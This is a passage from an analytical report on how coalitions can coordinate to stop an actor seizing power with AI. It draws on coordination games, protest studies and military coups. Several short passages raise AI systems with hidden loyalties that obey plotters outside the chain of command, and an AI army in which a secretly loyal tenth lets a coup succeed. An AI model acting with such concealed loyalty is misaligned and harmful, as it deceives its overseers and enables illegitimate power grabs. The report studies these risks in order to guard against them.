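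Employees are perhaps the best source of warnings, as the two dozen people who spoke to Axios demonstrate, but there are fewer of them as AI takes over their work. If 100 people know about a dangerous project and each independently has a 5 percent chance of speaking out, a warning is almost certain, but if only five people know, the chance falls to 23 percent.

Rival companies and governments also watch one another, with more expertise than the public and a strong interest in knowing who is ahead. But what a rival learns is private, and it may stay silent to protect its sources or because it is withholding similar models of its own. If it speaks, others may suspect it only wants to slow a competitor. Several rivals could therefore each be alarmed about the leader without knowing that the others were too.

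A fast rise may be easier to notice than a slow one, since a sudden jump is harder to explain away than a small step, but it also leaves less time to respond. Suppose the leader who becomes impossible to replace above 0.40 starts at 0.30, and the others need three months to organize. If he gains 0.05 a month and the first jump alarms everyone, they have one month left, which is too little. If he gains 0.01 a month and they recognize the danger only after he has gained 0.06, they have four months left and can still stop him. But if he can delay recognition until he has gained 0.08, only two months remain, and the slow rise succeeds too.

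If an AI project speeds up its own research, many powerful capabilities might arrive at around the same time, according to Forethought. Even then, people inside the project would see the jump first. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic shocked researchers, while customers could use only the weaker models the companies had released.

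## Do agreed limits help people recognise a transgression together?

A leader's opponents can try to counter salami tactics by agreeing beforehand on a line and resisting together if he crosses it. Constitutions and treaties contain many such lines, yet leaders have often crossed them without punishment. A written limit helps only if it changes what people expect of one another.

### Robbing one group and paying another

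Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can violate one group's rights while keeping another's support, and only a reaction from both groups will deter him. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use a version of Weingast's game with the payoffs below. Each entry lists what the ruler, group A and group B receive, in that order.

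| The ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob A and reward B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler robs a group, the group loses 6, but half of that is wasted, so he takes only 3. If he robs only group A, he gives group B 1 of the 3. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both groups resist.

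If the ruler robs both groups, A and B, the groups face a stag hunt. Resisting together raises each group's payoff from 2 to 7, and resisting alone lowers it to 1, so a group needs to see only a one-in-six chance that the other will resist. Robbing A alone is safer for the ruler. B then gets 9 by doing nothing, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by helping A to win, so B stays out whatever it expects A to do. A can predict this, so it doesn't resist either. The ruler collects 8, compared with the 6 he would get by robbing neither group.

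Weingast's solution depends on repetition. Suppose both groups resist every robbery, and both expect the ruler to rob them forever once either group fails to resist one. If B helps A resist, B gives up 2 today but gets 8 instead of 2 in every later round. This is worthwhile if B values a payoff in the next round at more than a quarter of the same payoff now. The ruler would get nothing from a robbery, so he doesn't attempt one.

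But repetition also allows a much worse outcome, in which the ruler robs A in every round, B takes its share, neither group resists, and nobody could gain by acting differently alone. The same people, with the same payoffs, can live under a limited ruler or an exploitative one, depending on what A and B expect of each other.

### What a constitution adds

Outside the game, the two groups may disagree about whether the ruler has robbed anyone, as when A calls a new tax theft and B thinks it fair. A constitution can then serve as a focal point, a rule whose violation people expect one another to treat as the cue to act.

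Suppose the groups are willing to defend each other against violations, and each would see a violation in 40 percent of the doubtful acts that the ruler might try against A. If they judge independently, both will object to the same act only 16 percent of the time. The ruler can then expect about 6.7 from trying one, compared with 6 for leaving A alone. If a written rule leads both groups to object to the same 40 percent, he can expect only 4.8 from an act picked at random, even though neither group has become braver or stricter. He can still choose acts that the rule permits, so the rule protects A only from the acts it forbids.

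Groups can agree on a rule more easily before they know whom the ruler will rob. A group that is equally likely to be the victim or the favorite can expect 5.5 per round from a ruler who robs one group, and 8 from one who robs nobody. Once B knows it is the favorite, it can expect 9 from the robbery rather than 8 without it, so it has a reason to argue that the rule doesn't apply.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had moved against the Whig party with the support of its Tory rivals. His successor, James II, alienated the Tories too, and leading figures from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed things the Crown must not do, such as raising money or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about much, but each could now expect the other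 to recognize these acts as violations.

Many constitutions never acquire this kind of support. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012) that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery, which kept causing crises. A text that everyone accepts may not help much when the groups disagree about something so basic.

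Cason and Mui had students play the game for money. When players met new partners every round and A and B couldn't communicate, rulers robbed someone in 92.5 percent of the later rounds. Letting A and B privately tell each other whether they intended to resist cut the rate to 75.3 percent, and also letting them keep the same partners for 50 rounds cut it to 44.3 percent. B's message mattered most. Joint resistance followed less than 4 percent of the time when only A announced that it would resist, but 48 to 70 percent of the time when both did.

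Repetition alone helped less, partly because rulers could remember who had opposed them. Among the eight-round games in which the ruler kept robbing people, B alone resisted the first robbery in nine, and in eight of those the ruler robbed B next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels so that rulers couldn't tell who had resisted, the share of favored players who resisted rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent. In a later experiment, they found the same rates of robbery and resistance when every player was a group instead of an individual.

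An aspiring dominant actor could use the same threat against any company or state that defends a rival's rights. But the players in these experiments always knew when a robbery had occurred, so their behavior is better evidence for private communication than for written limits.

### A court that can remove the leader

Leaders may accept limits because they need supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, models a leader who needs captains to fight for him and promises to pay them after he wins. Once in power, he is tempted to keep the money. The captains can foresee this, so he has to give them a way to punish him.

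In Myerson's numerical example, a ruler's income is 90 per unit of time and each of his rivals has 30 captains. To match them, he must pay 30 captains 2.5 each, or 75 in total. Keeping this promise gives him an expected payoff of 100 over time. If he cheats, his captains will desert him when the next challenger arrives, but he keeps the full 90 until then, which is worth 360. The threat of desertion is therefore too weak to stop him cheating, and nobody will fight for him. If the captains can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, cheating is worth nothing and his promise becomes credible.

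Myerson argues that a strong leader needs a court or council where his supporters regularly meet and judge how he treats them, so that they learn of one another's grievances and can react together. In his example, where the supporters are captains, a leader who deals with each captain separately can't recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 12 captains, while a leader whose court can remove him can compete with rivals who have up to 38.

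Myerson uses "personal constitution" for the standards that a leader's supporters expect him to meet. They may also hold him to a formal constitution if he has sworn to uphold it so often that breaking it would seem to them like cheating one of them. But they may not care how he treats people they regard as outsiders. They can protect one another and still act like B, taking a share of what the leader steals from everyone else.

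Myerson acknowledges that tyrants such as Stalin abused their courtiers by sowing suspicion among them. He treats these cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged what the leader would do later. A leader accepts a court only because he needs active supporters, and an aspiring dominant actor with AI systems to do the supporters' work might never have to accept one.

### Limits on powerful states

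States have no common court that can remove an aggressor, but the UN Security Council can approve a war or withhold approval. Since the Gulf War of 1991, governments have behaved as if failing to win its approval would harm them. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, finds this hard to explain if the Council's authority comes from law or morality. He argues that governments and citizens mostly want political reassurance about a war's consequences.

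On his account, a Council decision is a widely accepted political judgment on whether a use of force crosses a limit that others should defend. It acts as a focal point for states that want to restrain American power without giving up the benefits of working with the United States. A government that objects alone risks its relationship with Washington and achieves little. If the Council has refused to approve the use of force, that government has more reason to expect others to object too.

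In 2003, the United States failed to win the Council's approval for invading Iraq and invaded anyway. France and Germany stayed out, but no coalition came to Iraq's defense. Voeten's theory can accommodate this, since a shared judgment may make a war harder to wage without preventing it. Still, the invasion shows that states can agree that another state has broken a limit and be too weak or unwilling to do much about it.

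### Do shared beliefs matter more than power?

In their working paper, Boix and Svolik doubt that focal points decide whether allies remove a dictator. They accept that shared norms could coordinate a rebellion in principle, but because the stakes are so high, they expect the outcome to depend mainly on political facts, such as how power is distributed and what the allies gain by staying loyal.

In their model, suppose an ally receives 1 for loyalty, the penalty for joining a failed rebellion is 1, and half the allies must defect for a rebellion to succeed. If everyone knows exactly what a challenger would give them, any offer between 0 and 2 can lead to a successful rebellion or to none, depending on what the allies expect of one another. If each ally has a slightly different private estimate of the offer, they rebel when their estimates exceed 1, and focal beliefs have no separate effect.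 This result holds only if the offer stays uncertain. Allies who compared their estimates in a council might restore a range of offers where the outcome depends on their expectations, although the loyalty payments and penalties would still determine its width.

The history of the Soviet Politburo supports Boix and Svolik's conclusion that whether institutions work depends on the balance of power. The Politburo's rules did not change, but they stopped constraining Stalin once he was too strong to remove. His associates regained some independence during the Second World War because the war effort required it, and he attacked them as soon as the war ended. As his health declined between 1950 and 1952, they met without him about 40 times a year, with regular procedures and agendas. A defender of focal points could reply that these procedures gave Stalin's colleagues something to organize around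 once power had shifted, as they did when he died.

Each side's best evidence comes from a case where the factor it considers important changed. In the Politburo, behavior changed when power shifted, although the rules stayed almost the same. Cason and Mui's experiment varied communication while keeping the payoffs and the number of resisters required the same, and behavior changed there too. Boix and Svolik could fairly object that students playing for about $25 to $40 have little to fear.

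A better test would compare leaders of similar strength who did similar harm, only some of whom broke an explicit rule. If limits work as focal points, resistance should rise sharply when a leader breaks the rule, and groups that the violation didn't hurt should join in. If power determines resistance instead, it should depend on the leader's strength and the harm done, whether or not the leader broke a rule. The rule should be an old one, such as an inherited term limit, because leaders who are already weak are more likely to accept new limits, which would make the limits look more effective than they are.

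Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that power determines whether a coalition could win, and that an agreed limit can help it act while it can still win.

### What makes a limit usable?

Members must be able to observe a breach and to tell that the others have observed it. When President Yoon declared martial law, the South Korean constitution already gave the National Assembly the power to demand its end by majority vote, so lawmakers knew at once where to go and what to do. A rule against intending to seize power would give people no such cue, because they can't observe intent directly.

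Members should also agree on the limit before any of them knows that it will profit from a violation. A limit set after the act can look like a pretext for attacking the actor.

If an actor can approach a limit by small steps, he can use the tactics of Schelling's child at the water's edge. People can easily tell whether a president left office when the term ended, but they can keep arguing about whether a president's influence has become excessive. A numerical limit is clearer, but the coalition must set it low enough that it can still remove a ruler who reaches it. A limit of 0.40 would be useless against the ruler whom nobody could replace once he held more than 0.40 of the country's power, but at 0.30, two thirds of his allies could still remove him.

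Finally, the actor must not control the body that judges whether it has crossed the line. On February 25, 2022, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine, as *Legal Issues Surrounding Veto Use and Aggression* (2023) recounts. Within a week, the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5.

The veto in the UN Security Council does less damage if states treat any war of choice as a violation unless the Council has approved it. Russia could stop the Council from condemning its war, but it couldn't make the Council authorize it. A coalition can copy this rule by requiring the aspiring dominant actor to get approval, so that acting without it counts as a breach even if a judgment is blocked or never made.

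### Two proposed limits on AI

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends that no single person direct a large fraction of a government's military AI systems. A legislature could write this into law long before a crisis. But a leader can interpret "a large fraction" loosely, and even with a figure such as 20 percent, people would argue over whether to count machines, computing power or military strength. Breaches would be hard to see, because military systems are secret and an AI system with a hidden loyalty may obey someone outside the chain of command. The head of government may also control the inspectors.

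A narrower version of the law would be easier to use. It could require two officials who can't dismiss each other to approve every large deployment of military AI, and an inspector who answers to the legislature to confirm every month that they had done so. A missing confirmation would itself be a breach, and legislators could recognise it without seeing the classified details.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models absolutely bans them from helping any person or group to seize extreme and illegitimate power. Anthropic published the rule in advance, and a model that follows it could refuse to take part in a coup, as a loyal officer might. The rule is much weaker as a cue for other people, because a refusal happens in a private exchange that nobody else may see, and a would-be ruler can split a plan into tasks that each look harmless. Anthropic also writes the rule, trains the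 models and judges whether they comply, so outsiders couldn't easily tell if the company built an internal model without the ban.

Outside auditors could make the ban more useful to a coalition. If each company agreed to let auditors test every powerful model before the company used it internally, and to let them publish a simple pass or fail, other companies and governments would all get the same result at the same time. A company that refused the auditors access would already have broken the agreement, whether or not its model would have passed.

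## Do real protests behave as the threshold models say?

People can use an agreed limit to know when to act, but whether they do may depend on how they respond to news that others are joining. In threshold models, people are more willing to act when others do, so their actions are strategic complements. Actions are strategic substitutes when people are less willing to act because others will do it for them. Researchers have found both responses among real protesters.

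### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

In June 1953, half a million East Germans joined a revolt that was violently suppressed. The country had no more mass demonstrations until 1989. On September 4 of that year, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, about 1,200 people gathered at St. Nicholas Church in Leipzig with banners calling for an open country. From September 25, people marched through the city on thirteen Mondays in a row. More than 300,000 came on November 6, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

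The marches seem to have grown like Granovetter's crowd, but on a much larger scale. One marcher, whom Dale quotes in *Who were 'the people'?*, walked into the crowd alone, saw the police and felt no fear. This fits the idea that each new marcher makes protest feel safer for the next.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann gives more weight to what people learned. She interprets 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which people infer from others' actions something they couldn't see for themselves. Each march publicly revealed some of what had been hidden about the regime.

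Suppose 1,000 radicals will march regardless, and 4,000 moderates will march only if the state has treated them badly. Onlookers learn nothing new from a crowd of 1,000, but a crowd of 5,000 shows them that many ordinary people have grievances, and someone who had blamed her own troubles on bad luck may start to blame the government. On this account, moderates' participation is more informative than radicals', and a march's effect depends on turnout relative to expectations. If everyone expects 5,000 people and 3,000 come, the movement may falter, even though the same crowd would have greatly surprised people a week earlier, when they expected fewer.

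Turnout would have grown whether the crowds made protest safer or changed people's opinion of the government, so we can't tell from the growth alone which explanation is right. Other things also changed that autumn. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* mentions the growing number of refugees leaving the country and the leadership's refusal to reform. Churches gave dissidents somewhere to meet, and a study described in Berliner Zeitung (2025) found that the protests across East Germany led to Leipzig or spread from it. That suggests people had contacts and meeting places before there were crowds to watch.

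Asking the marchers afterwards doesn't settle the question either. In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents, and a large percentage said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, objects that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered differently if the revolution had failed.

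Lohmann also shows that people who believe they might decide the outcome need not be mistaken. In her example, at least three of ten people must revolt to bring down a regime. Success is worth 1 to everyone, including those who stay at home, and each person has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. The model has three equilibria. In the first, nobody acts. In the second, each person has a 3.6 percent chance of acting, and the revolt succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. In the third, each has a 28 percent chance of acting, and the revolt succeeds 57 percent of the time. A person in the third equilibrium who thinks she has a 28 percent chance of deciding the outcome is right. But Lohmann acknowledges that crowds of hundreds of thousands are hard to explain this way, because one person is so unlikely to make the difference.

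### Does hearing that others will march make people join?

An experiment can change what people expect of one another while the government and the march stay the same. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment with students at a Hong Kong university before the annual pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. The true figure was 17 percent. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students whether they had gone. The results cover 1,234 students.

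| Student's earlier guess | Heard the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

After hearing the figure, students who had guessed too low raised their forecast of actual turnout by about 4.5 percentage points and were less likely to march. Those who had guessed too high lowered their forecast by about 9.5 points and were more likely to march. Overall, each extra point of expected turnout reduced a student's chance of going by about half a point, the opposite of what Granovetter's model predicts.

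The experiment is well designed, but only 37 of the students marched. The increase among students who had guessed too high is statistically strong, but the decrease among those who had guessed too low is weak. The data also depend on students' own reports of whether they went. To test whether students answered honestly, Cantoni and colleagues ran a list experiment. They gave some students a list of statements, gave others the same list plus a sensitive one, and asked only how many statements each student agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement without exposing any individual. Students seemed just as willing to support Hong Kong's independence openly as anonymously. But only 22 percent openly supported violence in pursuit of political rights, compared with about 39 percent when the list hid their answers. This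 is direct evidence of preference falsification, though only on the most extreme question. Students who would admit to wanting independence probably had little reason to lie about a peaceful march.

Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why students stayed away when they expected more company, though the evidence for each is only suggestive. A march may need a certain number of people to show that the movement is alive, after which each extra marcher adds little. The students also thought that a larger march was more likely to win concessions but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Joining a small march is also a clearer sign of commitment than joining a large one. The students who turned out after learning that the march would be smaller than they had expected had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did, which suggests that some wanted to impress them.

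The researchers gave each student the figure privately, so students couldn't tell who else had heard it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of expected turnout, but not of common knowledge. The figure also described fellow students in general, and Cantoni and colleagues think most students already knew whether their close friends would go.

The students' plans did not predict their behavior well. Although 17 percent had said they would go or probably would, only 3 percent did. About 26,000 people marched in total, far fewer than the 143,000 the students had expected on average. A bookseller whom mainland authorities had detained was due to lead the march but pulled out that morning because he feared for his safety. His withdrawal may have kept others away.

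### Friends and classmates

People may respond differently to those they know than to strangers. In 2011, hundreds of thousands of Chilean high-school students skipped school to demand changes to the education system. *Collective action in networks* (González, 2020) used official attendance records for about 500,000 students on June 16, the first day of massive protests. It defined each student's network as everyone who had shared a class with that student since 2007, an average of 80 people.

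Friends often behave alike because they have similar backgrounds or teachers, even if they don't influence one another. To isolate influence, González looked at the classmates of a student's classmates, counting only those at other schools. Their absences during a protest that university students organized on May 12 affected how many of the student's own classmates skipped school on June 16, but shouldn't have affected the student in any other way.

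González found that classmates' absence had little effect on whether a student skipped school until about half of the student's network was absent. Beyond that, it made students more likely to skip, and each additional absence had the greatest effect when 60 to 70 percent of the network was absent. If everyone in the network was absent, a student's chance of skipping rose by about 20 percentage points. González considers this consistent with Granovetter's model.

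But the influence is too weak to produce Granovetter's runaway cascade. At a tipping point, each extra percentage point of participation must bring in more than one further point. If the whole 20-point increase happens as absence rises from 50 to 100 percent, each extra point of absence brings in only 0.4 of a point. An event that led another 10 percent of students to skip school would then raise absence by about 17 percentage points in total. Classmates therefore amplified the protest but could not have sustained it alone. The true effect may be larger, since González's method leaves out influences that a whole school shared, such as an assembly where everyone agreed to walk out.

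Skipping school is also only a rough measure of protest. Most high-school students in the Santiago crowd wore their uniforms, and González estimates from photographs that about 22 percent of those who skipped school there attended the rally. Others protested at their schools or stayed home. Yet skipping hurt students academically. Those who skipped on June 16 tended to miss more school later, and skipping that day increased their chance of having to repeat the year by a third.

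González found the same pattern in places with and without mobile internet coverage, and stronger effects in smaller networks. He takes this as a sign that students were conforming to their friends more than learning from them. Visibility to friends also seems to matter in Venezuela. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Free Ride*, Eubank and Kronick (2021) analyzed records covering nearly all cell-phone subscribers there. They found that people whose behavior was easier for peers to observe were much more likely to protest or sign a political petition than otherwise similar people. They think friends punish those who leave the work to others. If so, close ties can reduce free riding as well as help people coordinate. But the study didn't randomly assign how visible people were, so unmeasured differences between them could explain the result.

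Protest can also become a habit. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues used indirect incentives to get a random group of Hong Kong students to attend one march. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

### Coordination without new grievances

Social media might increase protest by exposing a government's misdeeds or by helping its existing opponents act together. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) tried to separate these effects using data from 625 Russian cities on the protests that followed the fraudulent parliamentary election of December 2011.

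Pavel Durov founded VK, Russia's most popular social network, soon after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly students who had been there with him. VK got an earlier start in their home cities than in cities that had sent students a few years before or after. Enikolopov and colleagues used this difference to estimate VK's effect on protests, and found that 10 percent more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19 percent.

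VK doesn't seem to have done this by turning people against the government. Cities with more VK users gave more votes to the ruling party, and their residents were less likely to say, weeks before the election, that they would join a protest. VK's effect was greater in large cities and appeared only once enough people used it. Among large cities with the same total number of users, those where users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, even though people discussed the fraud widely on both. Dissatisfied people apparently needed to be on the same network, not just have the same information.

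These estimates are less secure than they first appeared. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities. With the right ones, distance to Moscow and distance to Saint Petersburg were almost perfectly correlated. Including both made the number of Durov's fellow students from a city nearly useless for predicting VK use there. A standard measure of its predictive strength fell from about 11 to 0.7, and researchers usually want at least 10. The authors consider this a technical problem and prefer to use driving distances, which restore the relationship and leave their conclusions qualitatively unchanged. With either distance measure, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests. It is doubtful how much of this was due to VK, so the figures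 of 4.6 points and 19 percent are best treated as rough.

### When a ruler looks less popular

A government can lose support because people think it is losing support. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (*Endogenous Popularity*, 2024) ran four surveys in Russia in 2020 and 2021. They told some respondents that about two thirds of Russians supported Vladimir Putin and called this a strong and stable majority. They gave others the same figure but said it was lower than in recent years. Both descriptions were true. The favorable one had no measurable effect on respondents' own support for Putin, while the unfavorable one reduced it by 6 to 11 percentage points.

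Kuran's theory suggests that these people had disliked Putin all along and now felt freer to admit it. To check, Buckley and colleagues combined the descriptions with a list experiment, in which nobody had to reveal their view of Putin. If people had only become more honest, the unfavorable description would have lowered support for Putin in the direct answers but not in the list estimate. It lowered both, so at least some respondents seem to have sincerely changed their minds.

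Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found that list experiments put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls, but that the method itself probably lowers the figure. Buckley and colleagues reply that this bias should affect all respondents equally, whichever description they heard, and so should not change the difference between the groups.

The result supports Slee's doubt that a fixed "real" level of support always exists beneath people's behavior. An aspiring dominant actor could lose genuine as well as pretended supporters once it appeared to be in decline. But telling a pollster that you no longer support Putin is much easier than defying him. In *How popular is Putin really*, Buckley and colleagues expect growing repression to work against any such loss of support.

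### Why do the results differ?

A small calculation can reconcile some of these findings. It uses Lohmann's group of ten, in which success requires at least three people to act and is worth 1 to everyone. Suppose that joining a routine march reduces a person's payoff by 0.15, through lost time and discomfort, whether or not the march succeeds. Suppose also that joining a decisive uprising reduces it by 0.5, through punishment, if the uprising fails, and by nothing if it succeeds, because the people who would have punished the rebels are gone. The table gives one person's average gain from acting instead of staying home.

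| Chance that each of the others acts | Chance that this person decides the outcome | Gain in a routine march | Gain in a decisive uprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | −0.09 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 17% | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 27% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 7% | −0.08 | 0.06 |

If the others' chance of acting rises from 20 percent to 50, a person who would have joined the routine march stays home, because it will probably succeed without her. In the uprising, she still does better by acting. If their chance rises from 10 percent to 20, she switches from staying home to joining the uprising. The same person can therefore treat others' actions as substitutes for her own in a routine march and as complements in an uprising.

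The Hong Kong march was close to routine. It happened every year, the police mostly tolerated it, and people who stayed home could go the next time. Cantoni and colleagues expect complements to be more common in a one-time uprising that will either topple a regime or fail. They also expect the effects of repression to differ between countries. A larger crowd can make each person less safe if the government tolerates small protests but might crush a large one, whereas it spreads the risk if the government punishes protests of any size.

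But decisions to protest can be complements without a decisive moment. Chilean students influenced one another early in a long movement, when missing a day of school seemed to matter little. They were responding to classmates, whose approval they presumably cared about and whose absence they would notice, while the Hong Kong students were responding to a percentage. How well students knew the other participants may explain more of the difference between these two studies than the stakes do. Nobody has varied both in a single experiment, so their relative importance is unknown.

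### A coalition with only one chance

A coalition facing an aspiring dominant actor may resemble both cases in the table. Failure could bring ruin, but even if resistance succeeds, a company might lose its contracts or a state its trade. If a member who acts loses 0.15 regardless of the outcome and another 0.5 if the attempt fails, acting is worthwhile only when each of the others has roughly a 25 to 35 percent chance of acting. She stays out below that range because she fears acting alone, and above it because she can leave the job to the others. If the others agree to compensate her for the 0.15, her situation again matches the decisive uprising, and a higher chance of others acting no longer gives her a reason to stay out.

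The coalition should therefore be careful about advertising its strength. In the earlier example, six members face a leader with 40 percent of total capability. If everyone except B has made a binding commitment, they already hold 54 percent and don't need B's 6 percent to match the leader. If F is also undecided, the other four hold 34 percent, and B would bring the coalition level with the leader. "We need your 6 percent to match him" is then a better appeal than "almost everyone has joined", provided it is true.

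A coalition should also expect fewer members to act than promise to. If members kept their word as rarely as the Hong Kong students did, a coalition with pledges from 60 percent of its members could expect about 11 percent to act. Companies and governments may be more reliable, especially if they promise publicly, but a member who has to act first would be unwise to assume so.

The Chilean results suggest that early supporters should be concentrated. If 100 supporters were spread evenly across ten groups of 40 people, they would make up a quarter of each group, too few to have influenced the Chilean students. If they were all in four of those groups, they would make up 62.5 percent of each, within the range where classmates had the most influence. The other six groups would start with no supporters, so concentrating them makes sense only if four groups are enough to win or the other six can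 see them act and follow.

Finally, the Leipzig protests were spread over thirteen Mondays, so people who stayed home in September could see what happened to the marchers and join in October. A coalition that must act all at once can't learn this way, but it can hold smaller public tests beforehand, such as a joint statement or a brief, coordinated refusal to cooperate. These would show which members keep their promises while the coalition can still recover from a failure. But a lower turnout than expected could persuade members that the coalition is weaker than it is.

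## Do soldiers, states and AI workers follow the same logic?

One student's decision to join a march in Hong Kong made almost no difference, but an officer with a tank battalion, a king with an army or an engineer whom an AI company can't easily replace may matter a great deal. They are also few enough that each can consider what particular others will do.

### How plotters make other officers expect success

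In a military coup, the plotters are the aspiring dominant actor, and the officers who could stop them are the coalition. For his book *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in seven attempts in Ghana. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing. Good Authority describes two other ways to think of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side wins or as an election that the more popular side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they felt responsible for their soldiers and wanted to be on the side likely to win.

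Singh's game differs from the stag hunt because nobody can safely stay out of it. Suppose two officers must each back the government or the coup. A loyal officer gets 3 if both back the government, 2 if both back the coup, and 0 if they choose different sides and fight. He should back the coup if he thinks the other officer is more than 60 percent likely to do so. An officer who prefers the coup gets 3 if both back the coup and 2 if both back the government, so he should back the coup if he thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to. Their politics therefore affect their choices only when they think this likelihood is between 40 and 60 percent. If fighting gives each of them -10 instead of 0, the range shrinks to between 48 and 52 percent, so their politics matter less when they expect a fight to be worse.

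The plotters must then convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". They seize radio and television stations early for this reason. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) reproduces an interview from the same year in which Singh says that a broadcast works because everyone hears it at once, which makes it common knowledge. He was discussing the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who had used Twitter to call for an uprising. An officer who saw the message couldn't tell how many others in the army had seen it, and probably assumed that few had, since following Guaidó's account could mark a soldier as a traitor.

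The message also has to be believable. Singh told the radio program On the Media that Turkey's 2016 coup plotters made a mistake by having a newscaster read an unsigned statement. A general who shows his face is risking his life, so viewers can infer that he expects to win. Guaidó appeared in person, but the soldiers behind him were low-ranking, and Singh thought he needed a senior commander at his side.

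Plotters can get the same effect without a broadcast. In the interview with AXRP, Tom Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call the top commanders together, announce that a coup is under way and claim that everyone present has agreed. In fact only some have agreed and others have given vague answers, but nobody objects. Each commander sees the others' silence and knows that they have seen his.

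Suppose a loyal general thinks a colleague is as likely to support the coup as to oppose it, and that an opponent would speak up one time in five. If the colleague says nothing, the general should raise the chance that he supports the coup from 50 to 56 percent. This small change is enough to win over an officer whose threshold for joining the plotters is 52 percent. If eight of the ten generals at the table are loyal, each of the eight can reason this way about the others, and the coup can succeed with only two real supporters. The general would learn nothing from the silence if he thought no opponent would dare to speak.

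A minority can therefore prevail as long as the rest do nothing. Davidson thinks the same would be true of an army of AI systems if a tenth were secretly loyal to the plotters and the others were designed to stand aside in a constitutional crisis.

### A king on television

The coalition can use the same methods to defeat a coup. On February 23, 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 armed members of Spain's Civil Guard stormed the lower house of parliament and took the lawmakers hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) recounts that both men and a third plotter, General Alfonso Armada, claimed to be acting for King Juan Carlos. Nobody has proved that the king approved. An officer who would not have followed Tejero might follow the king and expect other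 officers to do the same.

Spain's king condemned the 1981 coup on television shortly after 1 am, and it ended hours later, according to *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026). He wore his military uniform with all his medals. Singh told On the Media that this broadcast defeated the coup.

Files that the Spanish government declassified in February 2026 suggest that the broadcast was only part of the explanation. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) describes an unsigned chronology in which, at 10:35 pm, the king ordered all the captains general, who commanded the country's military regions, to maintain constitutional order. The palace had already been in touch with them by then, and they had known his position for hours when he went on air.

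In his memoirs, Juan Carlos writes that half of the eleven captains general favored joining the coup but were not willing to go against him. Nothing in the files confirms or refutes this. If he is right, the generals may have held back because of his private calls, and the broadcast may then have ended anyone's hope that others would join. A general who had heard from the king only by telephone could still imagine that the other generals had been told something different. The broadcast ruled that out, both for him and for the junior officers whom the king had not called. But the generals may also have obeyed simply because he was the king and their commander in chief, whatever they expected of one another, and the Spanish case doesn't let us tell which explanation is right.

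### Is coordination enough to explain coups?

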